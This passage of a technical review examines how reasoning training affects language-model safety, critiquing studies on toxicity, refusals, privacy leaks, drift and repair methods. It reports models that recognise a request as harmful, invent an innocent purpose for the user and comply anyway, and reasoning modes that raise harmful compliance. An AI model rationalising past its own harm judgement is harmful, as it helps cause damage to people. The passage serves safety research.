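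The mathematics scores are averages over three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one from each route, so they don't show that the SFT model, s1.1-1.5B, got worse at mathematics. It scored 42.4% on MATH500, against 49.8% for the chat model it started from, and solved none of the AIME problems. SFT, which accounts for four of the six declines, was therefore also the only route with no gain in reasoning at that size.

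The averages by route have a less visible problem. Kini and colleagues compare every route with the same pool of chat models, but the chat models differ a lot in toxicity, from 8.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 32.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Comparing each reasoning model with the chat model that the paper assigns to it changes the order:

| Route | Rise in toxicity from the pooled average (points) | Average rise from the assigned chat model (points) |
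|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 21.7 |
| Distillation | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The paper describes the GRPO increase as milder than the SFT one, but the GRPO increase is larger when measured against the assigned baselines. The distilled models' average change is small because increases and decreases largely offset each other. Toxicity rose by about 11 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model, and fell by 17 and 5 points in the two larger Qwen models.

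### Refusals that look like breakage

The SFT models refused to answer simple moral questions 82.7% of the time, but they don't seem cautious overall, since they also gave out private data 82.7% of the time right after seeing three examples of how to refuse.

s1.1-1.5B is the clearest case. It "refused" every short ethics question when asked directly and none after seeing five worked examples. A model that objected to making moral judgements would probably not drop the objection so completely. More likely, it had not produced a verdict that the scoring software could recognise. (The two larger SFT models refused somewhat more often after the examples, so this may not explain their results.) Its toxicity score also hardly depended on the system prompt, at 40.4% when neutral, 43.3% when told to be offensive and 41.3% when told not to be. The chat model scored 11.9%, 27.5% and 10.5%. The training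 seems to have damaged the smaller model's ability to follow instructions in general.

Simplescaling's model card for *s1.1-1.5B* contains the note "Not evaluated" and a recommendation to use the 32-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's failures are weak evidence about a training route that works well at larger sizes, though it still makes sense to warn people about the model.

The results on the factual questions follow the same pattern. None of the three SFT models gave an exact answer for either year, and they refused about three quarters of the questions. When right answers inside longer outputs also count, the SFT models got 9.7%, 6.2% and 9.9% of the 2023 questions right, from smallest to largest, compared with 9.0%, 14.7% and 19.6% for their chat models. The smallest model therefore lost the answer format but not the knowledge, while the larger two lost some of both. DeepScaleR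 and the distilled Llama model also gave no exact answers.

The ethics scores need similar caution, even where no model refused to answer. Without examples, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 gave the right verdict on 37.0% of the short questions it answered, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. With five examples, it got 87.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, got 26.4% without examples. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models misunderstood the question or that the scorer misread the verdicts.

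### Where the models came from

Only the three SFT models, out of ten reasoning models, appear to have started from the chat models they are compared with. But Kini and colleagues call all the chat models "matched instruction-tuned baselines" and describe the three routes as ways of converting a chat model into a reasoning model.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists a base model as the parent of each of the four distilled models, so they did not receive the chat training that their baselines had. The SFT and distillation routes also differ little. According to simplescaling, s1.1 learned from R1's reasoning too, using about 1,000 examples where DeepSeek used 800,000. Both routes are SFT on text from the same teacher, with different amounts of data and different starting models, so comparing them cannot show that one method preserves behaviour better than the other.

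The GRPO route is the one that matters most for RLVR, and none of its three models is a chat model after RLVR:

- **Qwen3-4B** learned to reason by distillation, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Qwen first fine-tuned its small models on text from larger ones, with and without thinking. Then each small model wrote its own responses, and Qwen trained it to match the larger model's token probabilities. Neither phase used a checker's reward. The assigned baseline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, came out later and can't be its parent. A better baseline was available in Qwen3-4B itself with thinking off.
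- **Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507** is a separate release from Qwen that works only in thinking mode. It is a sibling of the assigned chat model, not a descendant.
- **DeepScaleR** did go through RLVR, but it started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and has no chat model in its ancestry.

Kini and colleagues also state that the GRPO models learned from process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. This is wrong for DeepScaleR, because *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview* explicitly rules out such partial credit.

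### A before-and-after pair inside the audit

DeepScaleR's true starting model is also in the audit, under distillation. Putting the two next to each other gives the comparison that the GRPO average was meant to provide. All figures are percentages from the audit:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (assigned baseline) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (before RLVR) | DeepScaleR (after RLVR) |
|---|---|---|---|
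| MATH500 | 49.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral system prompt | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Refusals of short ethics questions | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |
| Refusals of 2025 factual questions | 29.1 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| Private data leaked after examples of leaking | 96.3 | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| Private data leaked after examples of refusing | 42.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |

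DeepScaleR's toxicity is 11.7 points higher than the chat model's, and 11.4 of those points were there before RLVR began. The difference in ethics refusals was also there before RLVR. Refusals fell slightly during RLVR, but with 1,000 questions the fall is small enough to be chance.

Stereotyping rose by 4 points, but this is hard to interpret because the two rates being compared may come from samples of different sizes. DeepScaleR's rate is 43.04%, while the rates for the chat and distilled Qwen models are all whole numbers.

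Privacy is the exception. With examples of leaking in the prompt, the leak rate rose by 10.5 points. The published percentages are consistent with 1,800 requests per setting, which would make the rise about six standard errors if the requests were independent. RLVR may have made this model better at following the pattern in the prompt, even when the pattern is harmful. DeepScaleR still leaked far less than the chat model.

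These figures also undermine one of the paper's checks. To test whether mathematics training caused the toxicity, Kini and colleagues added DeepCoder-1.5B, which was trained with RLVR on programming problems. Its toxicity was 23.9%, almost the same as DeepScaleR's, and they took this as a sign that GRPO itself drives the effect. But Agentica trained both models from the same distilled model, which scored 23.3% before either run, so their toxicity is similar because they both inherited it from that model.

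DeepScaleR also accounts for nearly all of the GRPO route's other regressions. The route's 14.4% stereotyping rate averages DeepScaleR's 43.0% with the two Qwen3 models' 0.0% and 0.2%, and its 15.8% refusal rate averages DeepScaleR's 46.4% with their 0.2% and 0.7%. In both cases, most of DeepScaleR's excess was present before its reinforcement learning started. Toxicity is an exception, because the Qwen3 models scored 35.7% and 34.9%, against 8.6% for the chat model used as their baseline. The audit can't show whether thinking, distillation, reinforcement learning or the chat model's own extra training caused that difference.

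### Drift from the chat model

Kini and colleagues' explanation for the regressions is drift, meaning that reasoning training shifts a model's outputs broadly and nothing in the training protects the behaviour that people care about. They measure this with KL divergence. If P is the reasoning model, Q the chat model, x a prompt and y an output sampled from P, then

drift = E[ log P(y | x) − log Q(y | x) ]

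A drift of 2 means that a typical output is about e² ≈ 7 times as probable under the reasoning model as under the chat model. When a model writes a trace z before its answer y, the total splits into two parts:

drift of trace and answer = drift of trace + average drift of answer given the trace

The log-probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small differences add up. If the two models differ by 0.1 per token, the total difference is 2 for an answer of 20 tokens and 300 for a trace of 3,000 tokens. This is why Kini and colleagues regard training on long traces as a natural source of large drift.

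The drift estimates are for the 1.5-billion-parameter models. For comparison, the first row shows how far ordinary chat training had moved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from its base model. The ethics and toxicity figures are for neutral prompts.

| Model compared | Factual questions | Ethics | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, from its base model | 13.4 | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| DeepScaleR, from the chat model | 8.5 | 19.3 | 345.7 |
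| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from the chat model | 12.3 | 26.6 | 357.4 |
| s1.1-1.5B, from the chat model | 294.3 | 409.6 | 474.2 |

s1.1-1.5B has both the largest drift and the worst behaviour, as the drift account predicts. That pattern rests on three reasoning models, though, and two of them are parent and child. It also breaks down between tests. DeepScaleR's drift is 18 times larger on toxicity than on ethics, yet its toxicity rose by 12 points and its ethics refusals by 46. The toxicity test asks for about 150 words and the ethics test for one or two, so the totals are not on the same scale.

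Even a very large total drift need not mean that the answers changed. The drift of the answers alone can never exceed the drift of trace and answer together, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a chat model answers "Paris" and a reasoning model writes 500 tokens of thought before also answering "Paris". The total would be large because a chat model rarely writes such a trace, but the answer would be the same. Explaining worse answers would require measuring the drift of the answers themselves. Drift also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. Chat training moves a model a long way from its base too, usually for the better.

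The small drift values on factual questions don't fit the explanation based on long traces. A drift of 8.5 over a 500-token trace would be 0.017 per token, which is surprisingly little for two models trained so differently. Perhaps those outputs contained almost no reasoning.

The paper labels the DeepScaleR row as the step from chat model to GRPO, but DeepScaleR was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not from the chat model. DeepScaleR's drift from the chat model is smaller than R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's in all six settings that Kini and colleagues tried, including those with adversarial prompts. By this measure, RLVR left the model slightly closer to the chat model. The gap between the two drifts doesn't show how far RLVR itself moved the model, because KL divergences can't be subtracted like distances along a line. Measuring that would require comparing DeepScaleR directly with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

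Kini and colleagues fairly call their drift analysis diagnostic rather than causal. They also recommend that developers publish drift figures and add training terms that preserve chat behaviour. The effect of such terms also depends on the reference model. DeepScaleR's training included a KL penalty, but such a penalty could at best keep the model near the distilled one, so it could not restore habits the distilled model lacked. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, regularisation is returning with large-scale tool use, but it now limits drift from the model that generated the training samples, which doesn't protect the behaviour of a chat model from several stages earlier either.

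### Fitting the audit to the before-and-after tests

The audit is useful as it stands for somebody choosing between small open models. Released reasoning models of this size often produce more toxic text than chat models of the same size, and some fail to answer simple questions in the requested form. Which training stage is responsible doesn't matter for that choice. The person should look at the scores for the particular model, because the averages by route combine models that behave very differently.

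The audit is consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding of small changes in models tested before and after RLVR. On most measures, DeepScaleR also differed little from its starting model. But the two studies measured different things. Cho and colleagues counted harmful answers, while Kini and colleagues sent harmful requests only to distilled models, so the audit provides no evidence on whether RLVR makes models less likely to refuse them.

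Each study also makes up for a weakness in the other. Cho and colleagues' chat models had refusal behavior that training could have weakened, but their mathematics scores barely moved. DeepScaleR improved a great deal at mathematics, even if its gain on AIME was closer to the 14 points on its model card than to the 27 in the audit. However, its starting model already behaved worse than the chat model on several measures. Neither study took a well-behaved chat model and gave it enough RLVR to make it much better at reasoning.

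## Testing models trained on written-out reasoning

Researchers began putting harmful requests to R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1's largest distilled model with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the chat model it started from. They added OpenAI's o3-mini for reference and had GPT-4o judge the final answers. These are the shares of safe answers on three sets of harmful requests:

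| Model | General requests | Cyberattacks | Misuse of a code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% |

The distilled model was less safe than its parent on all three sets. With 377 requests, the drop on cyberattacks could be chance, but the other two drops are too large to be. Only one training stage separates the two models, so fine-tuning on R1's text is the likely cause, as Zhou and colleagues suspected. R1 was safer than V3 on general requests and much less safe with the code interpreter, but these differences are harder to interpret because several training stages could account for either one.

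Zhou and colleagues also concluded that distillation had reduced safety in every test, but their results contradict this. On jailbreak prompts, harmful compliance fell from 82.1% in Llama to 74.6% in the distilled model. The distilled model also wasn't simply more willing to answer. It fully answered 94.8% of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 96.8% for Llama, a difference of five questions.

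### Reasoning models that never had RLVR

Many later safety studies use distilled models as their examples of reasoning models, mostly for practical reasons. DeepSeek's distilled models are free to download and small enough for a university group to run. Training a new one also takes little compute, since s1.1 needed only about 1,000 examples, whereas RLVR requires a model to write many attempts at every problem. As a result, the literature on "reasoning training" is largely about SFT.

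Papers' labels don't always show how a model was trained. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) sorts its models into "RLVR-based" and "distillation-based" and puts Phi-4-Reasoning and Skywork-OR1 in the RLVR group. But Microsoft made Phi-4-Reasoning by SFT on traces from o3-mini, and Skywork-OR1 started from models distilled from R1. A difference between the two groups would therefore be weak evidence about the effects of RLVR.

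### Recognising harm and complying anyway

Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the 313 harmful requests in StrongReject. The models had learned to reason from harmless mathematics, science and code. They complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, while the baseline chat models complied with fewer than 5%.

The traces often followed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model first wrote that the request was illegal or dangerous, then attributed to the user an innocent purpose that nothing in the request suggested, and helped. GPT-5 found at least one such sentence in the traces for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the pattern explains only part of the problem. On 250 traces that people had also labelled, GPT-5 was right about 94% of the traces it flagged and caught 93%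 of the traces that showed the pattern.

Yong and Bach argue that the models had not forgotten what is harmful. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model correctly identified the request as harmful in its trace. When asked directly, the three models they checked labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe. The second test is weak because it contained no harmless requests, so a model that labelled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

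An experiment on s1.1-7B gives better evidence that the excuses matter. Yong and Bach measured the model's internal activations along two directions, one associated with complying and one with judging a request harmful. In 102 hand-labelled cases, they compared each excuse with a sentence the model wrote in its place when made to try again. The excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacement barely changed either. Artificially raising perceived harm after an excuse made the model refuse more often, so perceived harm does seem to influence the answer. The source of the excuses is less clear, because Yong and Bach did not find the most common phrases in s1.1's training data.

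The size of the increase in harmful compliance is less certain. Yong and Bach fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, which may cut off the reasoning before it reaches a refusal, and they counted answers as harmful if they scored at least 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, a low threshold. Zhao and colleagues, using other settings, found that s1.1-32B refused 49.4% of StrongReject requests with thinking on, so it complied with at most about half, which is below the bottom of Yong and Bach's range.

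Some of the baselines are also wrong for measuring the effect of training, because the distilled 7B and 8B models did not start from chat models. The s1.1 models did, and they provide the clearest evidence of damage.

Yong and Bach also present two models as cases of self-jailbreaking after reinforcement learning alone. One, Nvidia's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it had already learned from R1's traces. The result for the other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, would count against RLVR only if the model was trained from the chat model it is compared with.

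### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

Yin and colleagues looked for the point in the reasoning trace at which a refusal disappears. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether it will refuse, and applied it at every token of the trace. In poorly aligned models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the refusal score rose to a plateau about as high as in well-aligned models, then fell sharply over the last few tokens of the trace, just before the answer. Qwen3's thinking model showed little or no such drop.

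The high score during the trace may partly reflect the harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse, because the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones. The final drop is less likely to be a side effect of closing the trace, because well-aligned models also close their traces and their scores stay high. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Switching off 3% of the heads cut harmful answers to below 10%.

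Both studies find that a model can detect harm and still comply, but they differ on when the change happens. Yong and Bach found that perceived harm falls in the middle of the trace, as the excuses appear, whereas Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score stays steady until the very end. They used different probes and mostly different models, so both could be right. Running both probes on the same traces would help settle the question.

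### Penalising movement along a safety direction

If reasoning training pushes a model's activations away from refusal, a developer might prevent the damage by penalising that movement. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 reasoning examples distilled from a stronger model. Harmful compliance on 300 requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

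For the remedy, they first computed a safety direction S in each layer, the average difference between the original model's activations on a refusal and on a compliant answer. They then trained with

loss = imitation loss + γ × average of d² over the chosen layers

d = (activation after training − activation before) · S

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Movement in any other direction costs nothing. With γ = 0.5, harmful compliance returned to 10.0% in the smaller model and fell to 11.3% in the larger.

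These totals look like a full recovery, but the appendix tells a different story. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a thinking trace for 60% of the harmful requests. It gave harmful answers in 39.2% of those cases and in only 4.2% of the others. The penalty reduced the share with a trace to 18%. If nothing else had changed, harmful compliance would have been

0.18 × 39.2% + 0.82 × 4.2% ≈ 10.5%

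which is close to the measured 11.3%. When the model did think, it was as likely as before to give a harmful answer. The penalty seems to have worked by undoing some of the training that made it a reasoning model.

The 3-billion-parameter model produced a reasoning trace every time, but only 89 of the 270 responses counted as refusals were ordinary ones. The other 181 were repetitive loops, 56 of which had some harmful content. The judge was given only the text outside the trace, so a response that got stuck in the reasoning could be counted as safe. If the 56 partly harmful loops were counted as harmful, the model's rate of harmful responses would be 28.7%. We can't tell whether that would be better or worse than the model without the penalty, because there is no similar breakdown for that model.

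The experiments also can't show that the effect depends on the safety direction. Zhu and colleagues varied the layers and the strength of the penalty, but none of their runs penalised a random direction, which might have suppressed thinking just as well. Harmful compliance varied erratically with the penalty's strength. In the smaller model, it was 7.7% with γ = 0.01, 18.0% with 0.1 and 10.0% with 0.5. Each setting had one run, so chance in training may account for much of this variation.

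In several other settings, the fine-tuning did not increase harmful compliance. The rate fell from 12.7% to 5.0% in Gemma 3 4B and from 34.0% to 30.7% in Ministral 3 3B. It also fell slightly in both runs of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but that model wrote a reasoning trace for only one of the 300 requests, so it had hardly become a reasoning model.

These comparisons don't show what protected the models. The Gemma and Ministral runs used 24,337 examples instead of 10,000, so both the model and the amount of data changed. In another control, Zhu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary worked mathematics, and harmful compliance rose only to 12.7%. But those examples lacked the markers around the thinking trace and also came from a different collection, so the control can't separate the effects of these two differences.

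### Why imitation can move a model further

RLVR reinforces answers that a model already gives, while SFT can pull it towards text it would almost never have written. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a chat model solves a problem in its own style 39.9% of the time, solves it in a stronger model's style 0.1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Let p be its distribution over answers, and p* the distribution that remains if we drop the wrong answers and scale up the rest. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

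KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p*) + log( 1 / P(correct) )

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the KL divergence is smallest when q = p*, where it equals log(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92. A model that perfectly imitates the teacher's style is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9. RLVR would rarely sample the teacher's style, since a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove under simplifying assumptions that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting one. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use with both reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At similar gains on the new task, RLVR preserved the model's other abilities much better than SFT, even without a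 KL penalty.

KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. The training text seemed to matter more than the algorithm, because SFT on the outputs of an RLVR-trained model caused no more forgetting than RLVR. In the toy problem, SFT on answers chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

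This is a plausible explanation for the safety losses, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. They measured forgetting in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and coding, and acknowledge that they don't know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old abilities. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the smallest shift is small in absolute terms, because a model that starts with few correct answers still has to shift a lot.

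Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came closer to the question by including two safety sets among the tests of forgetting. They trained four chat models, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher for SFT. Here are the results for the two larger ones, in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement:

| Chat model | Training task | SFT gain | SFT loss on other tests | RLVR gain | RLVR loss on other tests |
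|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

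One objection to Cho and colleagues' finding that SFT damaged refusals much more than RLVR did is that their RLVR model had learned very little. That objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic results, where RLVR taught the models more than SFT did and barely lowered their average score across five tests. Only two of those tests concern safety, though, so the average could still hide a loss of refusals. If Llama's scores on both had fallen by 5 points, gains of about 4 points on each of the other three would have produced the same average. Training on arithmetic puzzles is also much narrower than the training behind a model like R1.

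Chen and colleagues agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that learning from its own text protects a model from forgetting, but they found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting. They also found that SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused severe forgetting, whereas collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. Evidently, as training changes the model, its old answers become less like what it would write now. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary SFT by making the teacher's data more like the model's own output, without changing the training method.

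### Repairing the damage

The easiest fix may be to include some safety examples in the reasoning training. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its chat model after adding 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 worked examples of reasoning about whether a request is safe to answer. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and scored no lower on the mathematics and science tests. About 37% of its safe outputs still contained excuses in the trace, so it had mainly become less compliant. That could also make it refuse more harmless requests, which their main evaluation of the fix did not measure.

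Repairing a finished reasoning model often costs some of its reasoning ability, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. Yin and colleagues tried to reduce it by selecting the examples on which the refusal score dropped most at the end of the trace. They compared 700 of these with the full set of 40,000:

| Training data | Harmful answers, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmful answers, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen-7B |
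|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 42.7% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 41.7% | 44.7% |

Training on the selected examples achieved most of the safety gain with a smaller loss of MMLU-Pro accuracy. The Llama model lost 1.0 point, compared with 2.0 on the full set, and the Qwen model lost 0.7 points, compared with 2.5. The other selection methods used at least eight times as many examples, so the smaller loss may come from training on less data. Training on a random set of 700 examples would show how much the selection itself contributes.

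Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. At rank 1, the correction to a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix has 7,168 adjustable numbers instead of about 12.8 million. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on refusals with rank-1 updates made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and kept reasoning scores close to the original. Low-rank training can still make a model less safe, though. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 for the reasoning fine-tuning that nearly doubled harmful compliance.

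The case for training on the model's own text also applies to repairs. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the equation above with "safe" in place of "correct", so the smallest repair keeps the model's own safe answers. A badly damaged model may write few of these, so *ThinkSafe* instructs it to refuse, filters the results with a safety classifier and fine-tunes it on what remains. The instruction shifts the text somewhat, but usually less than a different teacher would. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead rewrites existing safety data to resemble the model's own output. After training on a rewritten version of STAR-1, s1.1-7B gave harmful answers to 4.8% of the requests in BeaverTails, compared with 17.1% after training on the original, and kept more of its reasoning ability.

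Reinforcement learning with a safety reward trains a model on its own text by design. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared it with SFT on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using STAR-1 for both. SFT made the model much safer and left its AIME 2024 score about the same. Reinforcement learning improved both safety and the AIME score, but a small gain on 30 problems is weak evidence of better reasoning. Reinforcement learning is also slow. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues' method took about a seventh as long as GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and produced better safety and comparable reasoning.

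Training a model on its own text can still make it much less useful. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities it would give with extra guidance, such as a list of safety principles. *EOPSA* (2026) found that about 8% of tokens supplied 80% of the training signal, and that many of those tokens had nothing to do with safety. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) tested several versions of the method on a model that takes images as well as text. Two of the resulting models scored over 99% on one safety test, but judges found their answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% and 21% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Their answers had become shorter and their refusals more alike.

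A repaired model may also lose its safety again in later training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), small models learned safe behaviour from a safer teacher, either by imitating its text or from its corrections to their own text. At first, both groups gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of requests. After further fine-tuning, the rate rose to 15.5% for the models that had imitated the teacher and 5.2% for those the teacher had corrected.

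## Switching thinking on and off in one model

Safety training repairs a reasoning model by changing its weights. With a hybrid model, users can try something much simpler, which is to turn its thinking off. If reasoning in the trace leads a model to comply with harmful requests, as Yong and Bach found, the model might refuse more often without a trace.

Researchers put the same requests to one model with thinking on and then off. This isolates the effect of thinking but can't show what training did to the weights, which are the same in both settings. The comparison works for any behaviour, including moral judgements, but researchers have used it most often to study refusals.

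The switch may change more than how much the model thinks. Developers usually build it by fine-tuning the model on answers with and without thinking, each with a matching marker in the prompt. The model learns to answer directly from a separate set of examples, and if those include more refusals than the thinking examples, it will refuse more with thinking off even if thinking itself has no effect. Researchers can test this by leaving the model in thinking mode but closing the reasoning trace before it writes anything. If it refuses as often as it does with thinking switched off, the separate examples are probably not the cause.

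### An off switch that only partly works

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that has no thinking mode. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | Average output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 6.7% | 1,729 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 24.0% | 4,062 |
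| Qwen3-8B | On | 63.3% | 11,395 |

With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its trace empty but did some of the reasoning in the answer. Words such as "wait" and "hmm" appeared 184 times in its AIME answers and never in the chat model's. On three sets of mathematics and science questions, a judge model also found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the outputs that three Qwen3 models wrote with thinking off.

The judge's figures may make the switch look worse than it is. The sample prompt in the paper includes an instruction to reason step by step, and an ordinary chat model would show its working in response. The published verdicts cover only Qwen3 models, so they include no chat model for comparison. Qwen3-8B is also a generation newer than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could explain some of the difference in length.

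Wang and colleagues got better evidence by training two models from the same Qwen2.5 base, one only on direct answers and the other on both direct answers and answers with thinking. On MATH500, the model trained on both wrote 2,971 tokens per answer with thinking off, compared with 430 for the model trained only on direct answers. The difference was much smaller on AIME, at 854 tokens against 583, so how much thinking leaks into the off setting depends on the questions. Using more data and teaching the model to think before teaching it to switch reduced the leak but didn't eliminate it. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the off setting as "a softened form of thinking" and tries to separate the two modes by giving each its own part of every layer.

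None of these tests used harmful requests. Less reasoning may leak into the answers to such requests, since refusals are usually short and leave little room for it. Still, an on/off comparison may be comparing more reasoning with less, so finding no difference wouldn't show that reasoning has no effect. It helps to record the length of both the trace and the answer in each setting.

### More harmful answers from Qwen3 with thinking on

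Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested four Qwen3 models on three sets of harmful requests: HEx-PHI (300 requests), HarmBench (200) and AgentHarm (52). GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The table shows harmful compliance with thinking off and then on:

| Model | HEx-PHI | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% → 22.9% | 13.5% → 22.6% | 25.0% → 30.8% |
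| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% → 15.7% | 14.5% → 19.0% | 23.1% → 26.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% → 23.1% | 4.5% → 30.2% | 13.5% → 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% → 14.1% | 10.5% → 15.3% | 17.3% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all twelve comparisons, but only Qwen3-32B had a large increase on every set. For the other three models, the increase on AgentHarm was two or three requests. Some responses also seem to be missing from the counts. For example, the HarmBench rate for Qwen3-32B with thinking on is 30.21%, which is impossible with 200 requests but matches 58 out of 192. Eight missing responses would be too few to explain the 26-point increase.

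In one request, the user asks for a way to buy GameStop shares with borrowed money that multiplies the profit by ten and ignores the risks. Qwen3-4B refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it began by working out what the user wanted and how such trades work. Yan and colleagues quote the thinking trace as the response with thinking on, so GPT-4.1 may have graded traces as well as answers.

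Grading the trace can make a big difference, as figures from Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, show. They tested ten hybrid models and counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer was. On plain harmful requests, the models tended to be less safe with thinking on. For four of them, the paper also reports how often the answer alone was unsafe on SORRY-Bench:

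| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Turning thinking on raises the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.0 points if unsafe traces count, and by 1.5 points if only final answers count. Counting only final answers, the three Qwen3 models were still less safe with thinking on, by 2.7 to 6.3 points, but GLM-4.5-Air was safer. Li and colleagues also cite these figures when they discuss jailbreaks, so some of the requests may have been jailbreak attempts.

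Other tests of Qwen3 mostly gave similar results. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) used 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak and a different judge, and found that thinking raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% in the 14B, and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32B. In *SafeRBench* (2025), however, thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer and more likely to refuse.

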